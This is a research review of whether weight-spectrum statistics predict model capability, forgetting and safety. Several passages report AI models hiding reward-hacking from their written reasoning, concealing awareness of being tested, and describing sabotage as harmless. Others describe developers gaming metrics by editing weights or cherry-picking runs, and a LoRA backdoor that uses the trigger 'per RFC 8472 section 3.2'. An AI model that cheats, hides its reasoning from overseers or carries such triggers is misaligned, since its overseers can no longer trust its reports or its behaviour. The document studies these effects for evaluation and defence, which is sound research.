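These results show that some ways of changing alpha also improve a model, but not that improving alpha requires real learning. When people are trying to improve a statistic, it can be trusted only if there is no easy way to do so without improving the model.

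Pang and colleagues also chose $p$ based on performance rather than alpha. By the formula above, $p = 1$ would have given the updates the heaviest tails and turned HTMuon into ordinary gradient descent with momentum. They chose 0.125 because it gave good perplexity. They also tried a variant that replaces the gradient's singular values with a fixed heavy-tailed list. This lowered alpha relative to Muon and improved perplexity, but by less than HTMuon did. Some of HTMuon's gain therefore depends on information in the gradients that a heavy tail alone doesn't provide.

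Xiao and colleagues warn that applying their alpha penalty throughout training regularises the model too much, so they weaken it over time or switch it off at a threshold. They do the same for stable rank. A developer who optimised only for stable rank could reduce every matrix to a single direction and ruin the model.

Much of AlphaDecay's gain seems to come from giving different matrices different amounts of decay, and alpha is one of several workable guides for setting those amounts. He et al. also tried setting each matrix's decay by the size of its gradients. In the model with 135 million weights, this achieved 52% to 72% of alpha's improvement, depending on the base rate. The formula uses only where each alpha falls between the network's lowest and highest. Adding 10 to every alpha would not change the result, so the success of TempBalance and AlphaDecay is no evidence for the 2 to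 6 range.

The methods also disagree on what a good value is. HTMuon lowers alpha in most layers, while AlphaDecay raises it in the attention matrices. Xiao and colleagues try to reduce the stable rank, but Zou and colleagues generally associate a higher effective rank with better-distributed representations. Not knowing whether to raise or lower a statistic makes it harder to game, but that isn't a good reason to trust it.

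Even the comparison that motivated HTMuon is uncertain. Pang and colleagues trained two small models with Muon and with a variant called COSMOS, and report that COSMOS gave lower alphas and lower perplexity. They later report that HTMuon beat COSMOS by 1.07 and 1.04 at the same two sizes, which implies perplexities of 28.95 and 22.29 for COSMOS, slightly worse than Muon's in the table. Different settings may explain the reversal, but if the later figures are right, the optimiser with the lower alpha produced slightly worse models.

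### Changing alpha without any learning

Developers can also give a model a good alpha without teaching it anything. When Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed their networks' alphas inside the recommended range from the start, the networks still did worse than ordinary ones.

A developer can also edit alpha after training. As explained earlier, one can give an attention head's value projection any positive singular values and adjust the output projection to keep the model's outputs the same. The formula for HTMuon's updates also shows which values to choose. For a matrix whose $k$-th singular value is proportional to $k^{-1/4}$, alpha is

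$$1 + \frac{1}{2 \times 1/4} = 3,$$

comfortably inside the range. In a head with 128 dimensions, the size Zou and colleagues used, the largest singular value would be only about 3.4 times the smallest. The output projection's alpha might get worse as a result, so the trick may not improve an average over all matrices. But it would work on the value projections, where Zou and colleagues found alpha most sensitive to the training data.

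The evidence therefore supports only the weakest of the three possible meanings of "difficult to optimize directly", which is that developers seldom try. They would have more incentive to try if anyone began to judge models by these statistics.

### When the training recipe changes

Weight statistics can also become misleading by accident. In Zou and colleagues' controlled experiment, changing the learning-rate schedule moved many more matrices out of the 2 to 6 range than simplifying the data did. A new optimiser could have a similar effect. Pang and colleagues argue that Muon makes tails lighter, yet in their tests, models trained with Muon predicted text better than those trained with the standard optimiser, AdamW, at all four model sizes. They compared Muon's alphas with those of COSMOS, not AdamW, so it is unclear how much switching from AdamW would change them. But a team that switched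 and saw its alphas rise could easily mistake this for worse training.

A lab watching its own training run can tell fairly well whether a change in alpha comes from the data or the optimiser, because it knows what it changed and can train small models with the old and new recipes to learn what alpha is normal for each. An outsider comparing models from two companies usually doesn't know enough about either recipe to do this.

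The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is a different internal signal. Developers read it partly to check whether the model is cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a recent training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage containing some of the figures, which come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

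The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

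This case concerns text, not weights, so the comparison is limited. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but it can't compute anything without its weights. However, alpha and effective rank are only summaries of the weights, and they can change while the computation stays the same. The Google case shows that an internal signal can be informative before training puts pressure on it and much less informative afterwards. To test whether the same happens to weight statistics, researchers would need to optimise them deliberately and check what they still predict.

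### When teams keep the healthiest run

Teams can also optimize for a statistic by choosing the finished runs or data mixtures whose weights look healthiest. Zou and colleagues recommend something close to this, which is using weight statistics to adjust the data before benchmark scores change. If developers followed that advice, the statistics would become targets.

Choosing the best of several runs favors lucky ones, so it inflates a weight statistic just as it inflates a benchmark score. If each run has 18 borderline matrices, as in the earlier example, the number in range has a standard deviation of about 2.1, and the best of 20 equally good runs will have about four more matrices in range than the average run. This difference is larger than the gap of three matrices that Zou and colleagues interpret as lasting damage from simplified data.

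A team can check whether a benchmark score was luck by testing the chosen model on new questions. It can't check a weight statistic this way, because recomputing alpha from the same weights gives the same value. It would have to repeat the training with a different seed, which is very expensive for a large model. The team should still run ordinary tests on the chosen model, because the run with more matrices in range can be the worse one, as in Zou and colleagues' experiment with duplicate prompts.

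A developer may report the chosen run's statistics accurately, but outsiders can't tell how much of the result is luck unless they know how many runs the developer discarded.

### When outsiders depend on the developer

Deliberate misreporting is mainly a problem for people outside the lab. A lab has little reason to deceive itself about its own training run, although a team might want to impress its managers.

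A developer can mislead people without inventing a number. WeightWatcher searches for the start of the tail, while TempBalance and AlphaDecay use half of the eigenvalues, and Zhou and colleagues note that different methods can give different values for the exponent, alpha. A developer could compute alpha in several ways and publish the most flattering result. It could also rewrite the value projections before measuring them, then truthfully report their new alphas.

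Outsiders can check weight statistics only if they have the weights. Most people who use a closed model can't inspect its weight matrices, so they would have to rely on the developer for every alpha and effective rank. Anyone who can use the model, however, can test it with new questions and keep those questions private. The developer may have trained the model on similar questions, but it doesn't control which ones the tester asks or how the tester scores the answers.

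Developers have sometimes published reports late or not at all. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had apparently broken its public commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google later published a card, which an AI governance expert criticised as meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. If companies can leave out ordinary test results, they can also leave out weight statistics, which outsiders would find harder to measure themselves.

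Releasing a model's weights solves only part of this problem. Anyone can compute alpha or effective rank from released weights, but relative weight change and delta effective rank also require an earlier checkpoint. Mason-Williams and colleagues couldn't reset layers in GPT-2 or their large image models to their starting weights because they didn't have those weights. Zou and colleagues consider delta effective rank especially useful for detecting the effects of data, but outsiders often can't compute it even for an open model.

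A company could give an independent auditor access to the weights and checkpoints of a closed model. The auditor would need to confirm that the weights belong to the model customers use, and to choose the fitting method before seeing any results. For attention, using the products of the value and output matrices would also be safer than using the matrices separately.

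## Do weight statistics predict capability?

Researchers have mostly studied whether weight statistics predict capability by collecting finished models, computing a statistic for each, and checking whether the better models have lower values. Three such studies report strong relationships. Michael Mahoney co-wrote all three and developed the theory behind alpha with Charles Martin, so the studies are not independent tests of that theory.

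### Hundreds of public models

Martin and colleagues analysed hundreds of public models, mostly image classifiers, and took their accuracies from published figures. On the larger series, they got their best results not with alpha but with weighted alpha, the average over all layers of

$$\alpha \log \lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the layer's largest eigenvalue. A layer with an alpha of 3 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 contributes 6, using logarithms to base 10. If someone multiplies the whole matrix by 10, its largest eigenvalue becomes 10,000 and its contribution doubles to 12, while alpha stays at 3. So weighted alpha partly measures the size of the weights.

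The table gives Kendall's tau between accuracy and each of three statistics. A value of −1 means that models with a lower statistic were always more accurate.

| Series | Number of models | Log Frobenius norm | Log of largest eigenvalue | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

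Weighted alpha clearly beat the simpler measures only in the series of 19 models. Models within a series differ mainly in depth. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the deepest model was the most accurate and the shallowest the least, so counting layers might have predicted accuracy about as well. The perfect result for the four DenseNets isn't surprising, because two unrelated rankings of four models are identical or exactly reversed one time in 12.

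More seriously, the study's broadest analysis excludes the cases in which the statistics failed. Its summary table covers 108 of more than 400 models, because Martin and colleagues kept only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between the statistic and test error. The table also lists averages near 3.9 for both $R^2$ and Kendall's tau, neither of which can exceed 1, so the strength of the relationship is unclear even in the cases they kept.

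Martin and colleagues' comparison of two language models is closer to the question that Zou and colleagues ask. GPT and GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better data. Weighted alpha and the norms both ranked the two models in the wrong order. Weighted alpha was 9.62 for the better model and 7.01 for the worse one. Martin and colleagues traced the error to unusually small norms in many of GPT's layers. Plain alpha reached about 12 in some of GPT's layers but never exceeded 6 in GPT2-small.

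Here plain alpha did distinguish a model trained on poor data. But this is only one pair of models, and Martin and colleagues turned to plain alpha after weighted alpha had failed. Plain alpha also barely helped to rank the larger GPT-2 models, averaging 3.82 for the medium model, 3.97 for the large one and 3.81 for the extra-large one.

### Test error and the generalisation gap

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) studied language models more systematically in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*. They trained 360 transformers to translate text, varying the amount of data, model size and training settings, and added 51 public models from eight families. They tested 28 measures, including alpha, on these models.

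The study built on two large comparisons of image networks, by Jiang and colleagues in 2019 and Dziugaite and colleagues in 2020. Both tested how well many proposed measures predict generalisation, and found that a measure can work under some conditions but fail when the data, architecture or training method changes. This earlier work mostly tried to predict the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. But a model with a smaller gap isn't always better. If model A has a training error of 10% and a test error of 20%, and model B has 25% and 30%, B has the smaller gap but makes more errors on the test data.

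The distinction between the generalization gap and test error matters little for image networks that fit their training data perfectly, since the two are equal, but language models usually don't fit their data perfectly. Yang and colleagues found that several established measures predicted the gap well, but none of those computed from data predicted test error satisfactorily. Ranking models by their gap often put them in the opposite order from ranking them by test error. Alpha and similar measures of a spectrum's shape predicted test error better than norms did, without using any data.

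Yang and colleagues also discuss Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship holds within every group but reverses in the pooled data. For example, one family might have two models with alphas of 3.0 and 3.2 and accuracies of 72% and 70%, and another might have alphas of 4.0 and 4.2 and accuracies of 82% and 80%. The model with the lower alpha is more accurate in both families, but anyone who chose between the families by lower alpha would pick the less accurate one.

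A measure that uses no data is expected to track test error only within certain classes of models. This is because a model has only one average alpha, while benchmarks often rank the same models differently, so no single number can match all of the rankings.

### A formula based on the final layer

In the newest of the three studies, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) try to explain why weight spectra should predict quality. They divide a network into its final weight matrix $W$ and the earlier layers, which turn each input into a list of features. $W$ then turns those features into $m$ outputs.

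The marginal likelihood measures how good the features are. It is the average fit to the training answers over many random draws of the final matrix, with small weights more likely than large ones. It is high when many simple final matrices would fit well, which suggests that the features already capture most of what is needed to produce the answers. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a lower free energy is better.

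Computing this normally requires the training data. But suppose the network fits its training answers exactly and uses the smallest final matrix that can do so. Then $W$ itself contains the necessary information about the features, and most of the remaining terms are the same for all models trained on the same data. Leaving those out gives

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W) - \frac{1}{2m}\log\det(W^\top W) + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}.$$

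The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W)$, is the sum of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which equals the squared Frobenius norm of $W$, so the first term penalises large weights. The log-determinant is the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms, and the formula subtracts it, so a few eigenvalues close to zero raise the free energy a lot. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the calculation favours small weights, and the last term depends only on $\lambda$.

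For comparisons between finished image models, Wilson and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the free energy, which is $m/\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W)$. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1 + \log 2\pi}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}\right).$$

The two means are equal only when all the eigenvalues are equal, so this is another measure of how evenly a spectrum is spread. The earlier example matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(4,2,1,1)$, has eigenvalues of 16, 4, 1 and 1 and a free energy of 1.75. Doubling its largest entry lowers its effective rank from 3.36 to 2.67 and raises its free energy to 2.16.

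The derivation assumes a regression task and a perfect fit, and Wilson and colleagues note that large language models often don't reach zero loss. It also drops terms that cancel only between models trained on the same data, so the theory doesn't cover comparing models to see whether one data mixture produced broader learning than another.

### How strong are the correlations?

Wilson and colleagues compare free energy with accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was −0.71 for a large set of image classifiers from torchvision, a standard software library. It was −0.66 for six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. It was −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 397 billion weights, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

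With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two unrelated rankings of six models give a correlation at least as strong as Pythia's about 18% of the time, and one at least as strong as Qwen's about 10%. Both correlations are in the predicted direction, which makes chance less likely, but model size could explain them. Larger models in a family usually score higher, so anything else that changes with size will also correlate with the scores. Ranking the models by their number of weights would probably have predicted the scores better than free energy did.

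Free energy may change with model size because of how it is calculated. A language model's final matrix usually has far more outputs than features, which makes $\det(W^\top W)$ zero, so Wilson and colleagues use a version of the formula based on $WW^\top$. They acknowledge that this version isn't strictly comparable between models with different numbers of features, and larger models generally have more features.

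The sample of image models is larger, but the −0.71 was calculated without vision transformers or models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. Free energy didn't predict accuracy in either group. Wilson and colleagues compare it with earlier statistics in all the groups, and the pooled rank correlations are below. If low values indicate good models, every entry should be clearly negative.

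| Statistic | Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models | Current models, without dropout or vision transformers | Current models with dropout | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Weighted alpha | −0.87 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.17 |
| Plain alpha | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.77 |

No statistic works in all four groups. Free energy does well only in the group that excludes the models on which it fails. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents the final layer from developing the correlations that their theory needs, and that vision transformers don't divide neatly into features and a final layer. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer would have to know about such exceptions in advance.

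The pooled figure in the first column masks opposite trends in different architectures. Lower free energy went with higher accuracy among the older DenseNets (−0.80) and ResNets (−0.90), but with lower accuracy among the VGG models (0.81), which use dropout.

The correlation for weighted alpha, the measure Martin and colleagues prefer, changes from −0.87 for the older models to 0.53 for current ones. The wider range of architectures in the newer group partly explains this, but the correlation also weakened within the ResNets, from −1.00 to −0.20. The current weights were carefully tuned for accuracy, which Wilson and colleagues suspect may have over-regularised them. If so, the earlier relationship depended on how people trained networks at the time.

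Plain alpha has the wrong sign in three of the four groups, where models with higher alphas tended to be more accurate. Zou and colleagues count the matrices with alphas between 2 and 6 instead of averaging alpha. This result therefore doesn't test their measure directly, but it makes it harder to assume that alpha indicates quality across models in general.

Mason-Williams and colleagues changed one layer at a time within a single network, so model size could not confound their results. Besides alpha, they tested the largest singular value and an entropy closely related to effective rank, and neither correlated with accuracy. The caveat about alpha applies here too, because the reset and randomised layers had nearly the same spectrum.

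### Near-perfect correlations within one run

Wilson and colleagues also followed individual networks through training. Free energy correlated with test loss at about 0.93 to 0.99 for ResNet50 image classifiers, Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B.

Correlations this high are easy to get within one training run, because successive checkpoints are not independent. If a model's test loss falls at every checkpoint, the number of training steps has a perfect rank correlation with it, and so does anything else that rises at every checkpoint. The Pythia results would be stronger evidence if free energy had predicted something that the step count can't, such as a sudden loss in performance.

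The choice of matrix also matters. The Pythia results above use the output matrix. In Pythia-2.8B, free energy computed from the query and key matrices also correlated with better performance in every layer. In Pythia-12B, it correlated strongly in the opposite direction in most layers.

In the image networks, a steady trend can't be the whole explanation, because test loss reached its minimum partway through the run and then rose. But the analysis uses test data to set $\lambda$. Wilson and colleagues find the epoch with the lowest test loss, take the final matrix $W_*$ from that epoch, and use $\lambda = m/\mathrm{Tr}(W_*^\top W_*)$ for the whole run. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

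This choice helps to put the minimum of the free energy in the right place. Suppose only the overall size of the weights changes during training, so that $W = cW_*$ for some positive number $c$. The free energy is then

$$\mathcal{F} = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 - \log c + \text{constant},$$

which is lowest at $c = 1$, exactly the epoch with the lowest test loss. This would be true whatever the network had learned. Real spectra also change shape, so the choice of $\lambda$ doesn't explain the whole curve, but it does mean that the turning point is not an independent prediction.

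Wilson and colleagues report that when they recomputed $\lambda$ at every epoch, which requires no test data, the correlation became very poor for the image networks, though both methods worked for the language models. They list finding $\lambda$ in advance as future work, because it would let a developer stop training before a network overfits.

Wilson and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on images whose labels they had shuffled at random. The network could learn nothing that would apply to new images, so the best possible answer was to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Free energy still followed the test loss, with a correlation of 0.82, which they present as a success for their framework. But test loss on this task mostly measures how overconfident the network is, so a statistic can follow it closely without tracking whether the network has learned anything useful.

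### Using benchmarks to validate a replacement for benchmarks

All three studies treat ordinary test results as the truth. This is circular for the purpose of Zou and colleagues, who want weight statistics because benchmark scores can rise without broader learning. Agreement with those scores can't show that the statistics are better, and a statistic that matched them perfectly would add no information. When the two disagree, a study that treats the score as correct counts the disagreement against the statistic, even if the statistic was right.

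Predictions based on weight statistics can be distorted by inflated benchmark scores. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute alpha for every matrix in a model and use the resulting pattern as the model's signature. To predict a new model's benchmark scores, they find the models with the most similar signatures in a collection of up to 499 and average their scores, giving closer matches more weight. If those models had seen the test questions, their inflated scores would raise the prediction.

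The signature also mainly reflects a model's ancestry. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that training after pretraining hardly changes it. Llama-3.1 and Tulu 3, a model built from it, have nearly identical spectra, with an alpha of about 2.85 in the matrix shown. This makes signatures useful for tracing a model's origins, one of the study's main aims, but a good prediction for a new version of Llama may only show that Llama models tend to have similar scores. Two versions with the same ancestor would get similar predictions even if one had learned to reason much better.

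A statistic has to add something to the benchmark score. Let $T$ be performance on new tasks, $B$ the benchmark score and $S$ the weight statistic. If $B$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $T$ and 0.7 with $S$, and $S$ is related to $T$ only through $B$, then $S$ will have a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ with $T$. That would look impressive in a paper, but anyone who already knew the score would learn nothing from the statistic. A fairer test is to fit

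$$T = a + bB + cS$$

on one set of models and check whether including $S$ improves predictions for another set.

This requires a measure of $T$ that doesn't have the same faults as $B$. One option is a private test, which outsiders write after the models are finished and never publish. The models can't have memorised its questions, but they may still benefit from having trained on similar ones. Transfer tasks, which differ in kind from anything developers used to choose the data or the final model, would reduce that advantage. Researchers could also fine-tune each model on something new and measure how well it learns it and how much it forgets. A weight statistic would be useful if it predicted these outcomes better than the original benchmark score did.

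Researchers could also create models whose benchmark scores they know to be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by mixing a known number of copies of a test into training data. A useful weight statistic should separate the contaminated models from the clean ones and rank them all by how well they solve new problems.

Older comparisons of generalisation measures suggest testing whether a statistic responds to narrow data by varying the data, learning rate, model size and random seed separately, then checking that the relationship has the same sign in each set of runs. An average across all the runs could look good even if changing one setting reversed the relationship. Zou and colleagues' four runs cover three kinds of data and two learning-rate schedules, but never combine narrow data with a different schedule.

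Researchers also need to choose the statistic before they see the results. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) relates weight spectra to how well models perform on data unlike their training data. It groups the models by architecture and pretraining method, and reports an average absolute rank correlation of 0.82. But it picks the best statistic for each group using the outcomes the statistic is supposed to predict.

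In one group, of seven vision transformers, the chosen statistic has a correlation of 0.71. If researchers tried 11 unrelated statistics on seven models, the best would reach a correlation of at least 0.71, positive or negative, by chance about 64% of the time. Real statistics overlap, which lowers this figure, but picking the best one still inflates the result. Two measures that required running the models on data ranked the same seven perfectly.

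### Predicting what a model will forget

One study has directly compared weight changes with a measure of behaviour as predictors of forgetting after fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) wanted to know why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does, so they tested which measurement best predicts forgetting, whatever the training method.

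The winner was the forward KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$. For an input $x$ with possible answers $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over inputs from the new task. If the original model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and fine-tuning changes this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If fine-tuning changes it to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. Computing it requires running both models, but not on any data from the old tasks.

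For the main comparison, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. They tried five training methods, with about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints for each. They then fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each measurement.

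| Measurement | Share of variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 96% |
| Reverse KL divergence | 93% |
| Change in activations (two versions) | 52% and 55% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 34% |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 58% |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 58% |

Weight changes were informative about forgetting, but much less so than changes in behaviour. Some networks forgot after only small weight changes, while others went through large ones without forgetting. This fits the approximation used by Watts and colleagues, in which the harm depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The rank of the update was uninformative because every method produced full-rank updates.

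Shenfeld and colleagues also tested KL divergence with an intervention. They calculated which correct labels would keep the network's outputs closest to the original ones, then used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they used the measure to design a training method, and the method worked as predicted.

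The evidence is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting with six standard benchmarks. They found that KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, but gave no corresponding figures for weight changes. The large advantage of KL divergence over weight measures has therefore been shown only in the small image network.

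*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. The correlation is low partly because it pools 18 results from three tasks, and KL values were typically far higher on an arithmetic task than on the other two. Calculated separately for each task from the published numbers, the correlations are about 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, though each is based on only six results.

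Most of that agreement comes from the contrast between reinforcement learning, which had low KL divergence and little forgetting, and supervised fine-tuning, which usually had much more of both. KL divergence was much less useful for comparing supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's. In four of six such comparisons, the version with the higher KL divergence forgot less. One version of a Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks with a KL divergence of 3.0, while another lost 11.9 points with a KL divergence of 9.2.

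*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results for two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Higher KL divergence went with more forgetting after training on one dataset, but often with less forgetting after training on another. Each correlation uses only six results, so none is precise.

Even KL divergence, a direct measure of changed behaviour, predicts forgetting unreliably outside the small image network. Weight statistics might do better or worse in language models, but none of these three studies tested alpha or the effective rank of the weight matrices. Researchers could compute both from the same fine-tuned models and compare how well they and KL divergence predict the same outcomes.

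## Do weight statistics predict safety?

A model can score well on capability tests and still do harm. It might reveal private records from its training data, help with harmful requests, or cheat on its tasks. It might also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that switches on bad behaviour. Training on one narrow kind of harmful example can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To predict safety, a weight statistic would have to predict outcomes like these, which researchers measure separately from the weights.

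One reason safety researchers want a signal that doesn't depend on behaviour is that models increasingly recognise tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that these models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

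Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools for examining the internal activity of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. For some of its case studies, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, but it says this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. A model's written reasoning can also differ from what it tells users. AISI found that when Mythos Preview continued sabotage it had already reasoned about, it presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases.

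Recognising a test can change how a model behaves but not its weights, so its alpha and effective rank stay the same. Weight statistics therefore avoid this source of error, though they still have to be related to the harm to predict it.

### Privacy leakage in 88 small networks

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) is the closest direct test of the usual weight statistics. It examines whether WeightWatcher's statistics can predict how easily an attacker can tell which records a network was trained on. Using privacy leakage as the outcome avoids the circularity of checking weight statistics against benchmark scores.

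They used a strong attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many similar networks, called shadow models, some with a given record in their training data and some without it. The attacker then takes the target network's loss on that record, $\ell$, and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record used in training})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not used})}.$$

A high ratio suggests that the target network was trained on the record. Preen and Smith used 64 shadow models, so the attack requires a lot of computation. Computing a network's spectrum takes very little time, so even a rough prediction from the spectrum could help an organisation decide which networks to audit.

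They trained 44 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records. Each group combined 11 network shapes, two learning rates and two weight decay settings. The researchers measured the attack in two ways. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random outside record, so 0.5 is guessing. The strict measure is the share of training records that the attack identifies when it wrongly accuses only one outside record in 1,000. These are the rank correlations with both measures:

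| Statistic | AUC, images | AUC, table | Strict measure, images | Strict measure, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log alpha-norm (alpha combined with the size of the weights) | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Stable rank predicted AUC better than the generalisation gap did on both datasets, though test accuracy did nearly as well as stable rank on the images. Preen and Smith think stable rank mainly reflects capacity, since larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank. If so, layer width might have predicted leakage just as well, but they don't report that comparison.

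The strict measure is closer to a real attacker's goal of identifying a few people with near certainty. By this measure, stable rank failed to predict leakage on the image data, and the relationship reversed on the tabular data, where networks with a higher stable rank leaked less. Alpha was more consistent, as networks with a lower alpha leaked somewhat more on both datasets. This fits the idea that a very low alpha is a sign of overfitting.

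Preen and Smith also tested whether the spectrum adds information to the generalisation gap, an ordinary measure. On the image data, the gap explained 43% of the variation in AUC, stable rank explained 47%, and the two together explained 71%. Combining them also did better on the tabular data. This is good evidence that stable rank carries information that the gap doesn't. For the strict measure, however, the best combination explained only 19% of the variation on the image data and 16% on the tabular data. Preen and Smith fitted and evaluated each formula on the same 44 networks, so the formulas would probably explain less of the variation in new networks.

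The study doesn't show whether the link holds across architectures. All 88 networks were plain stacks with one to eight hidden layers, and each was trained for 100 passes over its data. Preen and Smith tested no transformers or convolutional networks, and they list this as a limitation.

### Hidden triggers in shared adapters

Researchers have tested measures of weight change more directly on backdoors. Many people download LoRA adapters, which are small files containing a low-rank update to a public base model. Access is less of a problem here than with closed models, because the user has both the update and the original weights.

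In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Lelle then added injections to the training data that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labeled "benign". With 25 such examples added to 546 clean ones, an adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights classified every injection that began with the phrase as benign. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was still 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's.

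For each matrix that an adapter changes, Lelle computed

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sqrt{mn}}.$$

This value is roughly the square root of the change variance. Lelle then calculated its standard deviation across all the matrices, which shows how uneven the update profile is. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether change variance and the update profile predict a safety outcome.

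The results depended heavily on the base model. This table gives the AUC for telling poisoned adapters from clean ones:

| Statistic | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights | Llama, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of update size | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average update size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy of the update's singular values | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
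| Adapters tested | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | 4 clean, 19 poisoned | 3 clean, 3 poisoned |

Unevenness separated the two groups perfectly in the smaller Qwen model but was little better than guessing in Llama. Average size separated them perfectly in Llama, but this is weak evidence. Lelle tested 19 statistics, and with three adapters in each group, an unrelated statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time.

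In the larger Qwen model, the random seed affected the unevenness more than the poisoned data did. Poisoning raised the unevenness by about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations in the smaller model. More clean adapters would give a better estimate of the variation between seeds but wouldn't reduce it.

Even the perfect result may not show that the statistic detects backdoors. Lelle also trained adapters for the smaller Qwen model with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, and the trigger worked no better in them than in a clean adapter. But all three scored above the highest clean adapter, and the one with 10 examples scored slightly above the one with 25, whose trigger always worked. The statistic seems to respond to the unusual training examples whether or not they produce a working backdoor. Every clean adapter was trained on the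 same 546 examples, so the experiment can't show whether adding a few harmless but unusual examples would also raise the score.

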